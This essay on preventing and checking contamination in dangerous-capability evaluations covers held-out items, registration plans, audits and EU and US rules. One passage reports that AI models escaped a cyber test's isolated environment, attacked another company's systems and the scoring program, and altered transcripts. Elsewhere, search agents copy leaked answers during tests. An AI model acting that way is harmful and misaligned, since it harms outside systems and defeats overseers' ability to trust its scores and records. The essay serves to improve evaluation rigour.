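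Calling a dangerous-capability test "private" is therefore too vague. A developer that commissions a secret biology test may own the questions and have read them all. It could then use them to filter training data or teach refusals, which can produce the misleadingly low scores described earlier. Readers need to know who had access to the questions and answers, and when.

### Items written after the cutoff

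Writing new items after training ends removes the need for a custodian before the test. However, before training, the developer can register only the instructions for writing the items, because the items don't exist yet. It adds a hash of them just before the run.

The source of a newly written question may already be in the training data, so the fact it tests must be newer than that data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates this by building questions from real-world knowledge that changed after a model's cutoff date. It also includes questions from before the cutoff, using two-month intervals for some of the older models, to track how a model's score changes across that date.

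Using material that appeared after training ended suits questions about facts that change, such as who holds an office. It is harder to see how it would work for the skills that concern biologists. Few new virology findings appear between the end of training and a model's release, and a model that does not know last month's findings may still be very good at fixing a failed experiment. Newly discovered software flaws are a more natural source of items for cyber tests.

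The method relies on the developer's stated cutoff, which outsiders usually can't verify. The items also stay useful only briefly once they are public, and Al-Lawati and colleagues note that constantly replacing them makes it hard to track progress over time. If the developer still has the old model, it can compare the old and new models by running both on the new set.

### Items generated from a random seed

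A program can produce new items from a template. For the yeast-dough question, it might pick four temperatures at random and work out which bowl would rise most. With 30 temperatures to choose from, there are 27,405 possible sets of four. A model that had memorized only "35 °C" would fail whenever that temperature was missing. A number called a seed determines all of the program's random choices, so anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce the exact test.

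The order of events makes the items unseen:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the program, with a salt, and names a public source of random numbers and a future date.
2. It freezes the model and publishes a hash of the weights, also with a salt.
3. On the named date, it takes the seed from the public source and generates the items.
4. It runs the test, then reveals the program so that others can regenerate the items.

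If the developer picked the seed, it could generate ten tests and report the one with the lowest score. Taking the seed from a public source, such as a national lottery draw, prevents this. The hash of the weights is evidence that the model existed before the draw, although only someone with access to the weights can check the hash.

Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the generating procedure because it lets others make fresh items when the old ones leak, and they also count it as a remedy for over-familiar patterns. That second claim seems too optimistic if the program is public before the model finishes training. A developer could then generate a million practice questions, intentionally or through a supplier of training data, and the model would become very good at questions about four bowls of dough without learning much else about baking. Publishing only a hash of the program until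 after the test avoids this the first time, but the templates would need to change for the next model.

Generated items are only as varied as their templates. A program can change the software versions, passwords and layout of a simulated company network, then check automatically whether the model's attack worked. Items about troubleshooting a laboratory protocol are much harder to generate, because somebody has to know the correct answer to each one.

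### Answers that a model finds during the test

None of these sources prevents run-time leakage, in which a model with web or file access finds the answers during the test. The Scale AI study *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

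Even if this means 15 percentage points, the overall score would change by less than half a point. Han and colleagues note that small differences can still reorder the leading models on Humanity's Last Exam. They also found signs that Hugging Face was not the only source, so blocking that site alone is an incomplete fix.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of help an agent can get from search results. At the lowest level, the results include addresses that name the test or a question number. At the middle level, pages give context about the question and narrow down where to look. At the highest level, a page states the answer, which the agent can simply copy. An evaluator who counts only copied answers will miss the first two levels.

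Anthropic found answers reached by unintended routes in its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6. The rerun described earlier used a multi-agent configuration. For the best single-agent configuration, an improved check found three more such solutions, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the problems. The score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. This could be slightly too low, since the model might have solved some of the three by intended routes in a rerun. Anthropic did not recheck the other single-agent configurations.

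The evaluator's own software can leak answers too. Xu and Chen began with an apparent improvement to a small model, which had also appeared on a second set of questions. A later audit found that the software had been sending the model each question's reference answer as part of the conversation. Testing on more unseen questions could not have revealed this, because the software attached the answer to every question.

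Angulo and colleagues emphasize that evaluators have to rule out run-time leakage separately for each run. A test's author can promise that the items are unpublished but cannot control which tools a later evaluator gives the model. The usual precautions are to cut off network access, remove answers from the test environment and read the transcripts afterwards. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, this kind of leakage was possible for 21 documents, and only one of them gave full information about such controls.

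Isolation can also fail when the model is good at breaking into computers, which is the skill a cyber evaluation measures. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment of such a test and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring program. The investigators also found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately, because a model that has broken out may also have changed the record of what it did.

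### Test files that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want test makers to publish items in a form that lets models answer them but not learn from them. They call such a set of items a contamination-resistant dataset. Recovering the original text from it must be impractical, models must respond to it much as they would to the original text, and it must work with many different models.

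Their proposal relies on a difference between training and using a transformer, the design behind most language models. Training on a question requires its tokens, but a model answering the question first turns the tokens into lists of numbers (keys and values), stores them in a cache, and then no longer needs the text. A test maker could run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache, one further list of numbers for the last token, and the answer in plain text. A developer would then translate the numbers into the form its own model uses.

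The files would be large but manageable. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 GB, and strong compression could reduce this to about 350 MB. A test with 200 items of 120 tokens each would need about 12 GB uncompressed, or 84 MB compressed.

It is less certain that the text would stay hidden. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover a prompt from its cache, though these work much less well on most newer designs. Their second condition, that a model responds to the cache as it would to the question, seems to allow a simpler attack. A developer could add an instruction to repeat the question and save the output as ordinary text. An honest developer would not do this, and the format would still keep crawlers from picking up readable questions by accident.

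The translation step is also a problem for safety tests. A model may score poorly because of errors in converting the numbers, and the developer could wrongly conclude that it lacks the capability. The approach does not suit long tasks in which the model acts and the environment responds, such as most cyber tests. It is a proposal so far, supported by other researchers' experiments on its separate parts. For now, an enclave seems a more practical way to keep a dangerous-capability test secret.

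### Private tests also lose their value

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found that private ones saturated about as much as public ones. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest level reached and their scores are too close to tell apart. The researchers measured this with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth models:

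saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to have a higher index, though the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own. Having a private test set made no reliable difference.

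The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If saturation were unrelated to privacy, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four was among the 29 saturated benchmarks. The result would therefore have missed the usual 5% significance threshold even if no private benchmark had been saturated, so the lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence that privacy doesn't matter.

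The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how the index treats uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on 400 items. The index is 0.86 (high saturation) with the square root and 0.05 (low saturation) with all 400 items. When they switched between the two item counts for the real benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking remained similar.

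Models can reach the top of a secret test without having seen its items, so saturation does not measure contamination. The models may have become better at the task, or developers may have aimed at a well-known format, which is how Akhtar and colleagues interpret their results. Their study therefore gives no reason to think that private items had leaked, or that secrecy fails to prevent exposed items from inflating scores.

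Developers have a reason not to rely on one private test set for years, even if it never leaks. Once every new model scores 95% on a secret biology test, for example, the developer can no longer use the test to make a rule-out claim. Someone then has to write harder items, and the developer has to decide what score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold.

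## Writing a registration for exposed items, and letting others check it

Few developers have the resources to write a new secret test for every model, and public items let outsiders compare a model with earlier ones. Many dangerous-capability evaluations will therefore include items that may be in the model's training data. A developer can still pre-register such a test, but must decide in advance how possible exposure will affect the conclusion.

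### What the plan must contain

An ordinary plan treats all items alike. If some may be exposed, the plan needs six more entries. A developer might word them like this for a biology test of 200 items:

| Entry | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Origin and date of each item | "Items 1–120 come from a test that its authors published, with answers, in March 2024. Four outside biologists wrote items 121–200 in May 2026. Annex A names everyone who has read them." |
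| Exposure class | "Items 1–120 are public and items 121–200 are held out. We count an item as public if we cannot establish its history." |
| Contamination checks and cut-offs | "We search all training data, including fine-tuning data, for any run of 13 tokens from an item. We also ask the model for the wording of one hidden wrong answer per item, and flag the item if it gives an exact copy." |
| Score that decides | "The score on items 121–200 decides. We will call the model below the threshold only if the one-sided 95% upper limit on that score is under 60%." |
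| Disagreement between checks | "We drop an item from the deciding score only if both checks flag it." |
| Later discounts | "If the deciding score reaches the threshold, no check outside this plan can lower it." |

An item often needs more than one date, because a new question can have an older source. For example, a biologist may write a question in May 2026 about an experiment published in 2023. The developer should record both dates, along with the date when anyone first sent the item to a model through an outside company's servers. The developer should also list who has read the item, because its own staff can have access to a test that is secret from everyone else, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

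The developer also has to assign the exposure classes before the run. Suppose the model solves 36 of the 80 held-out items, and staff then notice that 10 of them resemble a published laboratory protocol. If they reclassify the 10 as public, the held-out score falls from 45% to 37% (26 out of 70). Even if they are right about all 10, they had no reason to look for similar resemblances among the 44 items the model got wrong, so the new score is biased downwards.

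For each check, the plan should state whether flagged items will be removed from the score or only reported, and give the check's error rates. Without the error rates, if a check flags nothing, readers can't tell whether the items were absent from the training data or the check missed them.

### One set of results, four conclusions

The developer now runs the test, with a threshold of 60%. The model answers 84 of the 120 public items correctly (70%) and 36 of the 80 held-out items (45%).

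Over the whole test it has 120 correct answers out of 200, which is exactly 60%, so the pooled score meets the threshold. The held-out score is well below it. To allow for chance, the developer calculates the one-sided 95% upper limit, which will be above the model's true success rate in about 95 of 100 such tests:

upper limit = 0.45 + 1.645 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.54

Even the upper limit of 54% is below the threshold. The developer can therefore use the same run to claim that the model reached the threshold or fell below it, depending on which score the developer treats as decisive.

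The contamination checks add more possibilities. Suppose the text search flags 50 of the public items, and the model solved 45 of them. The memory probe flags 20 of those 50, and the model solved 19 of those 20. Neither check flags a held-out item.

| Score that the plan names as decisive | Score | Upper limit | Can the developer rule out the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 items | 60% | 66% | No, the score meets the threshold |
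| The 80 held-out items | 45% | 54% | Yes |
| The 150 items that the text search did not flag | 50% | 57% | Yes |
| The 180 items that the memory probe did not flag | 56% | 62% | No, the upper limit is too high |

All four choices are defensible. A developer that chose after seeing the results could pick the second or third row and release the model without extra safeguards. If the developer had planned to drop flagged public items, the result would also have depended on its rule for items on which the two checks disagree. Dropping an item only when both checks flag it leads to the fourth row, and dropping it when either does leads to the third. Requiring both flags is the more cautious choice here for a rule-out claim.

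The held-out score looks like the best one to name, because the public and held-out scores differ by 25 points (with a standard error of about 7 points), and chance would rarely produce such a gap. But exposure may not explain the whole gap, since the held-out items may be harder.

Suppose the developer had set the threshold at 60% because human experts averaged that score on the whole test. If the experts scored 65% on the public items and 52.5% on the held-out ones, half of the model's 25-point gap could come from difficulty. The right threshold for the held-out items would then be 52.5%, and the rule-out fails because the model's upper limit of 54% is above that. If the plan makes the held-out score decisive, the developer should therefore also set a threshold for the held-out items, based on how people did on them.

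The number of held-out items limits what the developer can conclude. With 80 items and a threshold of 60%, the upper limit is below the threshold only if the model solves 40 or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 45% would do this about 84% of the time, but one with a true rate of 55% only about 22%. A developer that expects the model to be near the threshold needs more items or must accept that the test will probably not show the model is below it.

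The rule against later discounts would matter if the plan had named the pooled score. The developer would see 60% overall and 45% on the held-out items, and would have good reason to suspect that exposure had raised the overall score. It would still have to treat the capability as present, even though the held-out score is probably closer to the truth. Otherwise the developer could reinterpret high scores but not low ones, which is the contamination excuse described earlier.

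The developer can get out of this position by registering a follow-up test on fresh items and keeping its safeguards in place until the results arrive. If the follow-up has 80 items as hard as those in the original test, a model with a true rate of 60% would wrongly pass about 4% of the time. The developer should also register how many follow-up tests it will allow itself, because a model that fails one could pass another by luck.

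The rule applies only to reasons for lowering a score. If staff discover after the run that the model refused 15 questions, they should act on this even though nobody planned to count refusals.

### Who can check each statement

A developer can register a plan and then not follow it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard discussed below, note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse AI developers of anything similar. But a plan is more useful if outsiders can check that the developer followed it, and the evidence they need depends on which statement in the plan they are checking.

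| The developer's statement | Evidence | Who can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We wrote the plan before the run" | Time stamp from an independent registry | Anyone | Secret trial runs |
| "We ran the test as planned" | Run logs, or a second run | Outside evaluators with access to the model | Missing or altered logs |
| "Nobody leaked the held-out items" | Access records | The custodian of the items | Unrecorded leaks |
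| "The training data contain no copies" | A search of the data | Auditors with access to the data | Paraphrases and translations |
| "These are all the training data" | A commitment to the data, with parts of the training repeated | Verifiers with data, code and computing power | Small additions |

A registry's time stamp is the easiest evidence to check. A date in the developer's own version-control system is weaker, because whoever saves a file there can set the date. Xu and Chen, whose missed hash commitment came up earlier, recorded a hash and a time for each frozen plan, and registered the fourth plan with the Open Science Framework. When they added to a plan later, they stated which results they had already seen. A developer could easily do the same, which would help readers judge any late change to an exposure class or cut-off.

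A complete run log contains every prompt, the model's full response, the settings and the time. Auditors can compare it with records that the evaluation team does not control, such as the computing centre's usage figures. If the log contains 200 calls and the usage figures show 2,000, the other 1,800 need to be explained.

Token counts can reveal subtler problems. Xu and Chen found the leaked reference answers described earlier by comparing the number of prompt tokens with the expected number, auditing the inputs, and testing trivial baselines. An auditor could catch the same fault in a biology test without reading the questions, because the prompts would be longer than the plan allowed. But logs cover only the test, so they don't show what was in the model's training data.

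Outside evaluators who run the test themselves do not have to trust the developer's logs. They should preferably use their own software, because with the developer's software they could repeat its faults and confirm a wrong score. Xu and Chen planted known faults in their evaluation software, then repeated the runs with the same software. In 9 of the 20 cases they could assess, the repeat reproduced the distorted result.

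A repeat run also won't produce identical text. When Xu and Chen moved one model to a different graphics processor, 58% of its responses changed, although their conclusions stayed the same. The plan should therefore specify how far two scores may differ before somebody investigates.

Evaluators who bring their own items provide the best protection against exposure, as long as the items don't leak during the test. They can show, for example, that a model scored 45% on 80 questions the developer had never seen, but they usually can't tell whether the training data included similar questions from elsewhere, such as a worksheet on the same protocol.

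An auditor can repeat the developer's search of the training data and confirm that it covered every stage of training. This is worth doing, since several of the failures described earlier happened because nobody had searched a particular source or somebody had trusted a wrong label. To protect held-out items, their custodian could give the auditor only hashes of the items' 13-token runs, which the auditor would compare with hashes of the training text.

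Hashing limits the search to exact wording. An auditor who can read the items can also use embeddings, but then has to decide which of the thousands of similar passages are versions of an item. Suppose an item asks why a particular cell culture died, and the training data include a forum thread about a culture that died for the same reason. Auditors might disagree about whether the thread is a paraphrase of the item or just ordinary biology. Nobody can read trillions of tokens to settle every case, and a better search would not resolve disagreements about what counts as a paraphrase.

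**Commitments to training data.** A search is worth little if the developer shows the auditor only part of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In the protocols they propose, a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model, roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the training data, the code and the random seed, so that it cannot change them later.
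2. It saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives the verifier this record.
3. The verifier picks some stretches of training and repeats them, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result closely matches the next.
4. The verifier also checks whether each saved copy gives unusually high probabilities to the data that supposedly came just before it, since models temporarily overfit to recent data.

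Repeating parts of the training can expose a developer that has replaced a large part of its dataset, but it is much less likely to expose one that has added a few test items. If training consists of 1,000 stretches, the developer adds the items to one of them, and the verifier repeats 20 at random, the verifier has a 2% chance of repeating the one that contains them. The check on recent data is unlikely to help, because the verifier can only look up documents the developer has disclosed.

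The verifier also needs the data, the saved copies and a lot of computing power, which a developer will be reluctant to give to an outsider. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove that a committed dataset produced a committed model without revealing either. Creating the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. The method is not yet practical for frontier models, which are many thousands of times larger and train for many steps.

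Even a perfect proof would not rule out paraphrases of test items, because it shows only which data the developer used, not what the data mean. If the committed data contain the Spanish version of the yeast-dough question used earlier, the proof will be valid but the item will still be exposed. A developer could extend the proof to show that no 13-token run from the test appears in the data, but this would still rule out only exact matches.

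### What the reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. It covers the quality of the report, not of the test. Under STREAM, a developer should state which results would have falsified its conclusions, whether it pre-registered those conditions, and which results would rule a capability in or out. A developer can meet the pre-registration item by answering that it did not pre-register anything, whereas PREP-Eval, a voluntary protocol by Carro and colleagues, includes pre-registration as a step. STREAM's summary checklist contains nothing about contamination.

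Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, but for any single test the Claude report satisfied at most 11 and the Gemini report at most 5. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. All three predate STREAM. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

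*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and derives a broader reporting framework that includes pre-registration, held-out items and contamination. However, evaluators can leave any field empty, and the published cards omit commitments made before a run. Reuel and colleagues leave those commitments to separate registries because they want to fill in the cards automatically from published material.

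They then applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published results. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. These figures cover AI tests in general, so reporting on dangerous capabilities may be better. But they suggest that outsiders rarely repeat a developer's test, and that they often get a meaningfully different result when they do.

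Developers' system cards have improved in places. In 2026 Anthropic published its rescoring of SWE-bench at every cut-off and its rewritten chart questions, as described earlier. But both concerned general ability, and the company published no comparison of public and private items for Claude Opus 5's biology and cyber tests. Carro and colleagues similarly complain that recent cards from several large developers contain very limited information on whether test data overlap with training data, or whether the developer ran other tests it did not report.

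### What the laws and pledges require

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3, which governs model evaluations, requires signatories to ensure that their tests have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but it doesn't require pre-registration.

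The glossary covers contamination under internal validity, which means that results are as accurate as possible and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. A developer may choose how to demonstrate this from a list that includes preventing the use of test data in training (for example by respecting canary strings), using large samples, repeating runs and inspecting transcripts. No particular check is compulsory, but a regulator could reasonably argue that a test with an exposed answer key has a flaw of the kind the definition rules out.

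Other parts of Appendix 3 would help outsiders check a plan. Signatories must generally appoint independent external evaluators. They must give evaluation teams, "as appropriate", relevant training data, test sets, and the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. They must also allow enough time, and twenty business days is appropriate for most tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluators' permission, which in principle stops developers from keeping held-out items on their servers.

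A developer can skip the external evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none, or if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second exemption requires, among other things, that the new model score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin. This comparison is misleading when exposure has inflated the older model's score more than the newer one's. Signatories must allow a safety margin for measurement error, but the appendix doesn't mention exposure as a source of error. A developer could therefore skip external evaluation because of a difference in contamination that probably only external evaluators would find.

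*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the full text, also reproduces the commitments on timing. Signatories notify the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, of their safety framework, which includes their criteria for acceptable risk. They also send the office a report on each model before placing the model on the market. The office may so learn a developer's criteria before the results, but the developer does not have to fix the items, the checks or the deciding score in advance.

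According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that imposes safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois was the third state to impose such duties, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require an independent audit every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its danger thresholds. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer then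 publishes the audit report with redactions.

The act's section on frameworks and audits requires neither pre-registration nor a contamination check. The auditor examines whether the developer met the legal requirements, not whether a test score was accurate. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently see a score of 71%, raise its threshold from 65% to 75%, and explain the change a few weeks later.

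The law could still make a voluntary plan more credible. If a developer promised in its framework to pre-register its tests and base its conclusions on held-out items, the annual audit would cover that promise. The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

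The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can already find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer whose model scored highly on public items could argue that the model had only repeated public answers, which fall under this exception. Held-out items would help an auditor judge that argument, since a high score on them is harder to explain as repetition.

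In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch staff assemble the training data, see who opens the held-out items and notice trial runs that outsiders would not hear about. Whether they can will depend on the terms, and neither pledge appears to include a promise to pre-register tests or to check for exposed items.

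None of these standards, laws and pledges requires a developer to pre-register a dangerous-capability evaluation or to run a specific contamination check. No developer seems to have publicly pre-registered such an evaluation, with or without a plan for exposed items. Developers do publish thresholds in advance, and the AI Security Institute writes plans before it tests a model but does not describe publishing them. Xu and Chen did register their tests, but these measured general skills in small open models. A company may have an unpublished plan, but outsiders could not use it to check the results.

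### Developers' reasons for not registering

Details of a test for weapons-related capabilities could help an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should sometimes leave them out of public reports. They recommend giving the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party. A developer can do the same with the hazardous parts of a registered plan, or publish a hash of them.

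Most entries about exposure contain nothing hazardous. A developer can publish that 120 items are public and 80 are held out, that the held-out score determines the result, and that the threshold is 60%, without revealing any questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that it can usually publish one example item too, redacted if necessary. One item adds little contamination and gives readers some idea of what the test measures.

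McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that evaluators work under intense time pressure. A contamination search adds to the work, especially if the developer plants reworded items to measure how many the search misses. But the developer can run the search while preparing the training data, months before the model is ready. Staff can also reuse most of the plan for the next model, updating only the items, dates and cut-offs.

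The objection is stronger for held-out items. Specialists may need months to write 80 good virology questions and have other experts attempt them. A developer that starts a few weeks before release will not have these questions ready and will have to rely on public items or an outside custodian. This is a reason to start earlier, but a small company may not have the money to do so.

The objection that elicitation methods change seems the most serious of the three. Evaluators often discover better prompts and tools after they get access to a model, and the EU code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. A developer that kept strictly to an old set-up could underestimate its model's capabilities and break the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits and five attempts per question among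 the methods developers have reported. Both could raise a score considerably.

Test formats change too. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which models choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which models must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A developer that had registered only the easier format would have missed this 9-point difference.

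A plan can allow for such discoveries by permitting changes that could reveal more capability and forbidding changes that could hide it. The developer registers a minimum set-up and always runs it. It may then add stronger tools, more attempts or a harder format with its own threshold, tuning them on separate items and labelling them as additions. A result that reaches the threshold in any run counts. If the registered set-up gives 52% and a new tool raises the score to 61%, the developer must act on the 61%. If a new prompt lowers the score to 48%, the developer must still act on the 52%.
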